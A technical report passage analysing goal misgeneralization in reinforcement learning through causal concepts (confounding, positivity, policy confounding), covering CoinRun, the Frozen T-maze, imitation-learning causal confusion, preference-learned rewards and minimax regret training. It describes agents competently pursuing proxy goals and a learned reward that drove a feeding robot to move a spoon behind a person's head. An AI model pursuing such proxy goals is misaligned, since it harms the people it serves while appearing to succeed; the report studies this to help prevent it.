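Of these cases, only the partner experiment has a common cause that we can identify directly from its design. We include the coin experiment for comparison.

| Case | Structure in training | What changed at test | Does "confounder" fit? |
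|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | Fork or chain | The coin moved | Only if the graph is a fork |
| Cheese in the top-right corner | Fork or chain; neither if the corner never moves | The cheese moved | Only if the graph is a fork |
| Yellow line | Two attributes of one object | The attributes went to two separate objects | No; nothing in the graph makes one attribute the right one |
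| Keys and chests | Chain from keys to chests opened to reward | Keys became plentiful and chests scarce | No; collecting keys is a mediator |
| Expert partner | Fork from the correct order to the partner's path and the reward | The partner began to avoid the correct order | Yes; the correct order is the confounder |

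## Is it confounding when the agent acts for itself?

In medicine or economics, confounding is a problem when researchers want to know the effect of an action but only have records of people who chose for themselves whether to take it. If healthier people are more likely to take up jogging, the records will make jogging look more helpful than it is. An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't rely on such records, because it tries actions itself and observes the rewards. Confounding in this sense would require something the agent doesn't observe that influences both its actions and its reward.

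### The player and the coach

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) compares a hockey player who learns from their own shots with a coach who learns by watching. In the example, the player is healthy half the time and close to the goal half the time, and the opposing goalie is healthy half the time. These three conditions are independent. The player shoots only when healthy and close. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy.

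The coach can see where the player is, but not whether the player is healthy. Half of the close shots that the coach sees go in, because they all come from a healthy player and only the goalie's health is left to chance:

P(goal | close, shoots) = 1/2

If the coach orders a shot from close range, however, the player may be injured:

P(goal | close, do(shoots)) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

The player's health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring, so it is a confounder for the coach but not for the player, who knows about it. For a healthy player close to the goal, both probabilities are 1/2.

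Schulte and Poupart prove that this holds in general when the learner knows every direct cause of the action. An intervention cuts the arrows into the action, but once the causes have known values, the action carries no further information about them, so cutting the arrows changes nothing. For an agent that observes everything that affects its choice of action a in state s, the expected reward R is therefore the same either way:

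E[R | do(a), s] = E[R | a, s]

The coin agent meets this condition. Its network has no memory, so for given weights, only the current picture and a random draw determine its move. The condition holds even when the picture shows only part of the level, because a coin off screen can affect the reward but not the move, so it can't confound the two.

The condition also holds for the agent that follows a partner around the spheres. The correct order influences the agent's moves only through what it observes, such as the partner's path and the agent's own past rewards. The order confounds the partner's path with the reward, but it doesn't bias what the agent can learn about the effects of its own moves.

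Moving right in CoinRun also has a real effect. In the invented figures used earlier, an agent that heads for the end collects the coin in 950 of 1,000 training levels, while an agent forced to stand still at the start would collect none. The agent has learned a true fact about its training levels, because forcing the character to the right does produce coins, whereas forcing a barometer down does nothing to the weather.

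### An empty column in the data

The hockey example also has a positivity problem, which is separate from hidden causes. An injured player never shoots, so even a player who knows about the injury has no data on what shooting while injured would achieve. Reinforcement learning agents partly avoid this problem by choosing some moves at random, which gives them data on many moves in the situations they meet. But the coin agent never sees the coin in the middle of a level during training, and random moves can't put it there.

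If the program gave the reward for reaching the end of the level instead of for touching the coin, the rewards in every training level would be unchanged. The two rules differ only when the coin is not at the end, for example when the agent runs past a coin in mid-level and reaches the wall. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same data must agree on it. The reward for running past a mid-level coin is therefore not identifiable. Their definition compares whole probability distributions, so it already assumes unlimited data.

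Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call it a problem of identifiability when a combination cannot occur, and a problem of estimability when it is only missing from the sample. The data alone may not show which problem it is. In their example, all 15 patients in one group received a treatment. Such patients might always receive it, or 1 percent of them might go without. If 1 percent go without, a group of 15 would still contain no untreated patient about 86 percent of the time (0.99^15).

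The coin agent has an identifiability problem because the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level. If levels with the coin elsewhere are rare rather than absent, as in the training that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies, it becomes an estimation problem.

Adjusting for the common cause doesn't help either. In the barometer example, we could compare falling and steady readings at the same air pressure. Here we would need to compare levels with the same layout but different coin positions, and there are none. Confounding and positivity violations are therefore separate problems, and either can occur without the other.

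| Case | Common cause left out? | Are the needed combinations in the data? | What would give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an ordinary barometer on storms | Yes, pressure | Yes | Adjusting for pressure |
| Effect of a perfect barometer on storms | Yes, pressure | No | Moving the column by hand |
| Effect of shooting, for an injured player who knows it | No | No | Shooting while injured |
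| Effect of running past a mid-level coin | No | No | Moving the coin |

Zivich and colleagues list three other ways to deal with an empty cell. One can restrict the question to cases the data cover, which for the coin agent means using it only on levels with the coin at the end. One can ask a different question, such as what range of answers the data allow. Or one can assume a statistical model that fills the gap, though the model may be wrong.

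A neural network always does the last of these, since it outputs a move for any picture it receives. Zivich and colleagues warn that flexible algorithms don't remove the need for assumptions. When they considered a random forest, a standard machine learning method, for their patients, the result depended on the minimum size of the groups it forms. Its estimates were close to those of a simple regression when the minimum was 10, but with a minimum of 5 the calculation could fail by dividing by zero.

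Langosco and colleagues diagnose their own experiments similarly. They write that the training levels in the coin game and the mazes underspecify the mapping from state to reward, so the agent inevitably learns the wrong goal if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

### A real effect that does not carry over

Pearl and Bareinboim study when a causal effect measured in one population also applies in another, a property they call transportability. In these terms, the coin agent found a real effect in its training levels that doesn't transport to the test levels. In the invented figures, heading for the end instead of standing still raises the chance of a reward by 95 percentage points in training and by 59 points in the test (assuming no coin lies at the starting point).

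If someone knows the effect for each coin position z, they can work out the effect in new levels by weighting each position by how common it is there. With P* for probabilities in the new levels, and if the effect at each position stays the same:

P*(reward | do(head for end)) = Σ P(reward | do(head for end), coin at z) × P*(coin at z)

The coin agent's training provides the terms of the first factor only for coins beside the wall, so the failure to transport comes from the same gap in the data. The designers can fill in the missing terms because they know that only contact with the coin is rewarded, but the agent lacks this information.

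This reading also applies to the agent that collected too many keys. In training, an extra key really did let the agent open one more chest, but that effect doesn't transport to levels with more keys than chests. As with moving right, this is a failure of transport that a common cause doesn't explain.

### The shorter causal model

An informal argument from online discussion of the coin experiment reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two causal models:

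```
move right → get the coin → reward
move right → reward
```

In training, an agent that reaches the end always gets the coin, so both models predict the same data. A learner biased towards short descriptions would favour the second model because it is shorter, and under that model the agent has no reason to turn aside for a coin.

In this argument, touching the coin is a mediator in a causal chain, and neither model contains a common cause. The argument's proponent calls the mistake "causal confusion", but the second model holds for the training levels. It only leaves out a step, as "smoking causes cancer" leaves out tar. The omission matters when someone changes the missing step. A person who knew only that smoking causes cancer would expect the usual risk from a cigarette that produced no tar, even if smoking caused cancer only through tar. Similarly, an agent that has only the second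 model will predict the usual reward after the coin has moved.

A weakness of the argument is that training adjusted the coin agent's function from pictures to moves, and the agent was not choosing between causal models. The shorter causal model need not correspond to the function that is easier for a network to learn.

### Copying a driver

Confounding in the strict sense does occur when a system learns from someone else's choices. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) therefore presents methods for learning from another agent's records without assuming there are no hidden confounders.

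The term "causal confusion" comes from work on imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake only when the light is on, and drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

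The confounder is what happened a moment earlier:

```
previous state and action → brake light now
previous state and action → pedestrian in view now → driver brakes now
```

De Haan and colleagues also call the light itself a confounder, using the word more loosely. Switching the light on by hand wouldn't make the driver brake, so the light predicts braking without causing it, just as the barometer predicts storms.

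De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the network could see. In Pong, the network's average score fell from 15.0 to −4.0, although it predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the network without it. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers, in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

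For one of their fixes, they trained a single network that could use any subset of the features, ran it in the game with different subsets, and looked for the subset that earned the most reward. In Pong, this raised the score from −4.0 to 11.6. A reinforcement learning agent gets this kind of feedback on its actions from the start, so it is much less exposed to this form of confounding.

The same repair would not work on the coin agent's training levels. A policy that used only the wall and a policy that used only the coin would both earn 9.5 per level in the invented figures, so running them would reveal no difference. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the coin agent as a case of causal confusion because it confused running to the right with getting the coin. Both the driver and the coin agent rely on the wrong feature, but acting in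 the training environment corrects only the driver's mistake.

### Predictive models turned into agents

A network can go wrong because it sees too much, as with the brake light, or because the expert saw more than it does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second case with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that lacks this knowledge but is trained on records of the expert's choices correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize in whichever box the expert opens.

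When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is 1/2. The prize's location confounds the choice and the outcome in the expert's records, but it has no influence on the model's choice. If the model can observe the prize's location, the error disappears.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five varied, and only the experts knew them. A model trained on expert games learned that flipping one of those five switches meant it was now set correctly. When the model played for itself, it overestimated its chance of success. Further training on its own games reduced the measured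 gap between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The model found the correct code about as often as before (16.3 percent of the time before the further training and 17.1 percent after).

The hidden variable can also be the player's identity. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time and those who start with a heart win half the time. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although diamonds are the best choice for a player who will keep choosing them.

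Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own winning games leads to the best strategy. In this game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Learning from its own actions again removes the confounding. After the first retraining, a model that starts with a diamond always continues with diamonds, so its own games show how often it wins from that start.

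### Learning a reward from people's preferences

Some systems first learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples, then train a policy on it. The learned reward can be wrong even if the choices are right. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots. They generated preferences from a known true reward so they could compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

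| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues' causal graph includes features that affect the reward and nuisance features that don't, and the two kinds may correlate because they share a cause. In the feeding task, though, the main problem was again missing data, since nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the person's face. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved towards the back of the head, so the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the head. Tien and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, where the agent receives the true reward throughout training.

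There is a clearer common cause when the people who judge a chatbot's answers also write the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. Expertise affects both which answers a person sees and which they prefer, so it is a confounder. Assigning questions to people at random would remove the confounding.

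A related experiment used a dataset in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups also wrote different kinds of questions. When the training data paired each kind of question only with its own group's standard, three different reward models all scored just under 55 percent on the opposite pairings, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of those pairings.

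The models in this test had been told which standard each judge was using, so the confounder was no longer hidden, but the lack of overlap remained, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. They treat positivity and the absence of confounding as separate assumptions, and another of their experiments comes close to violating positivity without any confounding. They computed preferences by a fixed formula from an answer's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, varied how strongly the two were correlated in training, and tested the models on answers in which the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on those answers was 64.5 percent after training with no correlation and 57.8 percent with a correlation of 0.9. This experiment is closer to the coin game than the others, because the feedback was correct and no hidden cause affected it. But the combinations the models needed were rare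 in training, not absent, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to a statistical problem that unlimited data could solve, whereas more levels would not solve the coin agent's problem.

### The best case for calling it confounding

The coin agent's training algorithm has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts the return from the current picture. The algorithm uses this prediction to measure whether a move turned out better than expected. The critic learns by regression, like a statistician working from records. The agent controls its moves but not where the walls and coins are placed.

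Suppose the graph of the training levels is a fork, so that moving the wall alone would not move the coin. If the critic assigns credit to the wall, it treats a correlate as a cause, which is confounding in the strict sense, with the wall as the supposed cause. The theory allows this. Schulte and Poupart note that interventions are well defined for any variable, including the player's position on the ice. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a training method based on interventions on the state, do(s), and distinguishes these from observing s.

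Langosco and colleagues found a critic that fits this description. They compared its predictions for 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

But the same researchers found that the actor did not share the critic's mistake. They let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was touching the wall, so an actor that followed the critic should have stayed there. Instead, it continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. Confounding may explain why the critic assigned the wall a high value, but the actor's behaviour made this a case of goal misgeneralization.

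The defence also assumes that the graph is a fork. If it is a chain, moving the wall also moves the reward, so the critic's credit to the wall was correct. Under either graph, adjusting for the layout could not have corrected any error in the critic, because the coin's position never varied within a layout.

Some epidemiologists use "structural confounding" for data in which some combinations of values never occur. *Association of car ownership and physical activity*, a health study across several countries, uses the term when it reports that its samples from South Africa and Ghana contained no car owners with high income and little education. The coin game would also qualify. However, the study defines structural confounding as a violation of positivity, and measuring more common causes would only have created more empty combinations.

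The claim that the agent never sets the features also needs qualifying. The agent doesn't place the wall, but it brings the wall into view by moving right, so its behaviour helps determine which features appear together in the pictures it learns from.

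## Can the agent's own policy create the correlation?

In CoinRun, the level generator puts the coin beside the wall regardless of what the agent does. By contrast, *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes environments in which two features are unrelated until the agent develops a routine that correlates them, an effect the paper calls policy confounding. In its everyday example, an office robot fetches coffee by one route and photocopies by another. One day the usual route to the coffee machine is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee.

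### A maze where location replaces memory

Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of each episode. It then has to travel to the right-hand end of a small maze, which has a green exit and a purple exit. The reward is +1 for the exit that matches the signal, −1 for the other exit, and −0.1 for every step. The agent sees its location at every step, and its network receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

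An agent that wanders at random needs both the signal and its location to predict the reward at an exit. A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the matching exit. Once it is on one of these paths, its location shows which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal without losing reward. The reward doesn't require separate paths, though. Other routes are just as short, and if the green and purple routes shared a cell, the agent would still need to remember the signal there.

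To test the agents, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made an agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. The agent's location then corresponded to the wrong signal. The agents did well in the original maze and badly in the icy one, although they could have reached the same cells during training. Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization.

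An agent that slips and then walks to the wrong exit fits the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization, because it still navigates competently. But the experiments measured average returns, which don't show how often agents did this and how often they got stuck.

### Two graphs for one maze

When the agent acts at random, the graph is:

```
actions → location
signal, location → reward
```

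When it follows the optimal policy, the graph is:

```
signal → first action → location
signal, location → reward
```

(Strictly, the program draws the paying exit and the signal reveals it. The two always match, so one variable can stand for both.)

The second graph contains a back-door path from location to reward:

location ← first action ← signal → reward

The policy creates this path by making the first action depend on the signal. Suau and colleagues call the policy itself the confounder. That term fits data pooled from several policies, but a single fixed policy is the same in every episode, so it can't make two variables vary together. In this report's stricter usage, the signal is the confounder and the policy connects it to the location.

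These invented figures show the difference this makes. Each row describes 1,000 arrivals at the green exit. The figures assume that both signals are equally common overall and ignore the penalty for steps.

| Source of the data | Arrivals after a green signal | Arrivals after a purple signal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Optimal policy | 1,000 | 0 | +1 |
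| One-tenth random, nine-tenths optimal | 950 | 50 | +0.9 |

Random actions have the same effect as an intervention on location, because they cut its link to the signal. The adjustment formula gives the same answer:

E[reward | do(location = green exit)] = (+1) × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0

The optimal policy's data doesn't include the −1 in this formula, because the agent never reaches the green exit after a purple signal. Policy confounding therefore comes with a positivity problem here. Unlike the coin agent, this agent could solve the problem itself by sometimes walking to the other exit.

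This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent can learn the effects of its own actions if it knows everything that influences them. The optimal agent correctly predicts the reward for its next move on its usual path. It would be wrong to assume that the location is enough to predict the reward regardless of how it got there.

But if the learner no longer has the information that influenced its recorded actions, it has the same hidden-information problem as a model that copies a better-informed expert. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on Atari games in which giving the data-collecting policy more memory than the learner changed the average score by about 10 percent.

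### The definition and the theorem

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding in terms of what a network keeps from its observations. Let s be the full state, including any relevant history, and let Φ(s) be the variables that the network keeps. This representation is Markov if, for every state s and action a,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

and if Φ(s) and a also determine the probabilities of what Φ will be next. In other words, when two states look the same to the network, the same action must bring the same reward and the same chances of what follows. In the T-maze, the signal and the location together are enough, but neither is enough alone.

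A representation is π-Markov if it meets these conditions for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Under the optimal policy, location alone is enough after the first move. If the policy never moves, the network needs no variables because nothing changes.

A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the corresponding probabilities for the next step differ. The left-hand side is the reward in the states that π visits. The right-hand side sets the kept variables to the same values but considers every state that shares them, including states that π never visits. For the green exit in the T-maze, the left-hand side is +1 and the right-hand side is ±1, because the reward is +1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one.

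Their Theorem 1 concerns a minimal Markov representation, one from which no variable can be dropped. If some π-Markov representation contains only some of those variables, then π confounds that smaller representation. Without confounding, the smaller representation would give the right rewards and probabilities in every state, so it would be Markov and the larger one would not be minimal.

This definition is broader than confounding by a common cause because its right-hand side includes unvisited states. Another of their mazes, Diversion, meets their definition of policy confounding without a common cause. The agent sees which column and row it is in, and its best route stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. Once it sticks to that route, the row never varies and can't correlate with anything, which is a positivity problem.

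A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, the time since the start predicts where it is, so the agent could navigate by a clock alone. Suau and colleagues interpret some earlier findings this way, including cases where agents chose their moves using a game timer or clouds in the background.

### Which agents formed the habit?

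The third environment, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent can't see whether it has the key. In training, it always starts near the key, so it can learn that being far along the corridor means it already has the key. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.

Suau and colleagues compared two standard training algorithms in all three environments, averaging over 10 random seeds. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from what the current policy has just done. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that can include the behaviour of much older policies.

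With PPO, returns in the altered environments first rose and then fell as the agent committed to one path. With DQN, they stayed optimal long after the agent had settled on a policy. Further tests in the T-maze show that the data made the difference:

| Training in the T-maze | Performance on the ice |
|---|---|
| PPO | Rose, then fell |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | Stayed high |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps | Fell after the early exploration |
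| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps, 10% random actions kept throughout | Stayed high |
| PPO, 20% of actions replaced by random ones | Stayed high |

A small buffer soon contains only recent behaviour, which follows the two usual paths. Random actions keep adding episodes in which the location and the signal don't match.

Noise also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door. A later version of the corridor, from Suau's follow-up *Breaking Habits*, suggests why. In that version, an agent that moves left or right at random already has the key on 83.2 percent of its visits to the last cell before the door. An optimal agent with 20 percent of its moves replaced by random ones would still make the best move 90 percent of the time, and would have the key on about 99.9 percent of those visits. Such noise therefore produces almost no examples of arriving without the key.

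### Why PPO failed although it uses advantages

The follow-up argues that the advantage function, a standard part of PPO, reduces policy confounding. This seems to conflict with PPO's failure in the earlier experiments.

The argument uses two quantities. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take. The advantage is the difference, Q − V. It is positive when an action is better than what the policy does on average. If the critic, which estimates V, sees only Φ(s), it averages over all states that look the same to it:

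A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Let p be the probability of this particular state and action given Φ(s), and let Q_other be the average of Q over the other states and actions that share Φ(s). Then V(Φ(s)) = p × Q(s, a) + (1 − p) × Q_other. Substituting this gives Theorem 1 of the follow-up:

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q_other)

Common combinations of state and action therefore have small advantages, other things being equal. Suau calculated the values for the last cell before the door, assuming that the critic's only input is the agent's location. If the agent has the key, moving right from this cell opens the door and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

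| Chance of making the best move | Chance of having the key there | Q, right with key | Advantage, right with key | Q, right without key | Advantage, right without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

An agent trained on Q gets a full-sized update toward moving right every time it arrives with the key, even when it already moves right almost every time. It gets no update when it arrives without the key and moves right. If the agent is trained on advantages instead, a routine success with the key has almost no effect, and a rare mistake is strongly discouraged.

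Subtracting V doesn't change the average update over unlimited data, but it matters in training because each batch is small and may contain only the common case. Larger batches can therefore help agents trained on Q. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

In all three environments, PPO agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q did badly in the altered ones. Results were similar with REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm.

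The earlier PPO agents probably failed because most implementations normalize advantages. They subtract the batch mean and divide by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale that the theorem describes. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that 0, 0, ε and 2ε normalize to the same values as 0, 0, 1 and 2, however small ε is.

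The effect on the corridor agent can be large. Take an invented batch of ten moves from the last cell, all made with the key by the agent in the bottom row of the table. Nine are moves to the right, with an advantage of 0.006, and one is a move to the left, with an advantage of −0.044. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so each move to the right now counts as

(0.006 − 0.001) / 0.015 ≈ 0.33

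This is more than 50 times its original size. The habit keeps getting strong reinforcement after the agent has little left to learn on its usual path.

Suau first proposed normalization as a hypothesis and then tested it. With normalized advantages, PPO did badly in the altered Key2Door corridor, as the hypothesis predicted. This supports the explanation, although the test differed from the earlier experiments in using a higher learning rate and a smaller penalty per step, and in letting the Key2Door agent see whether it had the key.

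Qi, Zhou and Lee (*Best Practice Critic Optimization*, 2026) found a similar effect of normalization in a language model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems. As the model came close to solving them all, normalization kept the updates large. Removing it left the training reward about the same and improved scores on separate competition problems. The improvement was modest when the training set had about 40,300 problems, which they think is because training had not yet converged. They did not study policy confounding, but their results support the idea that normalization does the most harm once a policy has little left to learn.

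Advantages don't guarantee that an agent will use the right variables. The theorem assumes that Q comes at least partly from observed returns, because a network that estimated Q could drop the same variables as the critic. Suau also draws no conclusions about more complex tasks, since all three environments were built to expose the problem.

### A graph that changes during training

Suau and colleagues also tracked how much the T-maze agent used the signal during training. They switched the signal in the agent's stack of observations from green to purple, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the agent's move probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right of the maze. That effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's influence at the starting cell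 kept growing.

The agent therefore learned to use the signal near the exits and later stopped using it there. It needed the signal to find the two paths, but once it followed those paths, the signal was redundant after the first move.

So the environment alone doesn't determine the causal graph that explains the shortcut. The rules of the maze were the same throughout training, but the arrow from the signal to the first action appeared only as the policy developed. A graph drawn for the untrained agent would show no correlation for the network to exploit. If the agent learns from a replay buffer, the relevant correlation depends on the mix of policies that generated the data in the buffer.

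The follow-up found that agents trained with advantages kept using the signal throughout the T-maze and kept taking varied paths. Agents trained on Q settled on the top path after green and the bottom path after purple. Advantages may therefore have helped partly by keeping the correlation imperfect, as well as by reducing the network's tendency to exploit it.

In the coin experiment, the designers planted the correlation, and it held for every policy from the first random move.

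| | Coin at the end of the level | Frozen T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the features go together? | The level generator | The paths the agent settles on |
| Do they go together when the agent acts at random? | Yes | No |
| Can the agent produce the missing combinations in training? | No | Yes |
| What does the test change? | The coin's position | The agent's path |

More random moves or a larger replay buffer can therefore help in the T-maze but not in the coin game.

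Some cases combine both kinds of correlation. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped maze with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. The designers chose this pairing, but the colour predicts the best move only as long as the agent goes straight to the goal. If the agent visits the other arms first, it needs different moves against the same background.

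In an experiment with 100 seeds, PPO learned all four versions perfectly but failed on a new background colour. A method that made the agent explore before each training episode did better on the new colour. But Weltevrede and colleagues warn that exploration can create new misleading correlations, because an agent may learn inaccurate values for states it rarely visits. Their method therefore trains the agent only on data collected after the exploration phase.

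## How much variation in training separates the two goals?

If the coin agent failed only because its training levels never showed a coin away from the wall, adding a few such levels should fix the failure. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels markedly improved the agent's behavior and came close to fixing it. In other tasks, agents kept the wrong goal even though their training contained enough information to rule it out.

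### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues built a game on a 14-by-14 grid. Each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gets a reward of +1 for picking up an apple and −1 for running into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield earns no reward. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters around and on apples once the monsters are gone.

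The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little practice without them. In the test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and always preferring shields. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

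Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million of the short episodes, and its performance had stopped changing by then, so too little training does not explain the failure.

Shah and colleagues point out that the short-episode agents earned rewards for eating apples and never earned anything for a shield. Someone reading a log of these episodes could write down the whole reward function and work out that shields are useless without monsters. But training only adjusted the network's moves in the situations that came up, and in nearly all of those situations shields were worth having. Whether positivity holds therefore depends on what is being estimated, because the data amply covered the reward for each object but barely covered which move is best on a grid without monsters.

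### Nearly optimal with the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies how rare the levels that separate the two goals can be. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level cannot discourage the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some amount C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

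Real training rarely finds a perfect policy, so the paper assumes that training can end at any policy whose expected return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 applies to returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, and its return on the intended goal there is more than β × C below the best possible.

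Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 980 of 1,000 training levels, so α is 0.02. Let β be 0.9, and assume that a mouse heading for the corner never reaches cheese that is elsewhere.

| Policy | Cheese found in 980 corner levels | Cheese found in 20 other levels | Average return in training | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
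| Go to the cheese | 980 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Go to the corner | 980 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Go to the cheese, but get stuck in 3% of levels | 950.6 | 19.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, training could end at any of these policies. The corner policy even has a higher training return than a policy that has the right goal but is slightly clumsy.

The proof uses the same arithmetic. A policy that pursues the proxy has zero loss in non-distinguishing levels and a loss of at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.

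Even when α is just above ε, a policy can ignore the cheese in most of the distinguishing levels and stay within the tolerance. If it loses 1 in each distinguishing level where it ignores the cheese, and does so in a fraction f of them, its average loss is α × f, which is within the tolerance as long as f ≤ ε/α. With ε at 0.05, the policy can ignore the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels when α is 0.1, and in a tenth of them when α is 0.5.

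The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. It does not model the network's inductive biases, and nobody can determine ε for a training run in advance.

When α is 0, better optimization cannot help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a general lemma covering this case, which it calls goal-environment ambiguity. When α is above 0, a perfect optimizer would have to learn to reach the cheese in every level that training can produce.

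### Training on the worst levels

The regret of a policy in a level is the return it gives up there:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return in the level

The corner policy has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, and its average regret in training is 0.02. If an adversary, usually another program, chose the training levels to maximize regret, it would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the average regret would rise to 1.

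Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on its worst-case mix of levels. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of that minimum earns a return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the deployment mix. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy could be optimal in every level. The minimum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mix. The share α doesn't affect this result, because the adversary can choose any level. The researchers also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal on every mix is within ε of the minimax solution.

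The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose some mazes have two identical doors with the cheese behind one of them, and the mouse can open only one. No policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5 in these mazes. A policy that misses the cheese half the time in ordinary mazes has a regret of 0.5 there too, so its worst-case regret is no higher than that of a policy that never misses it there. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how the adversary, once the agent's regret has reached this bound on all levels, samples only levels where regret can't fall any further.

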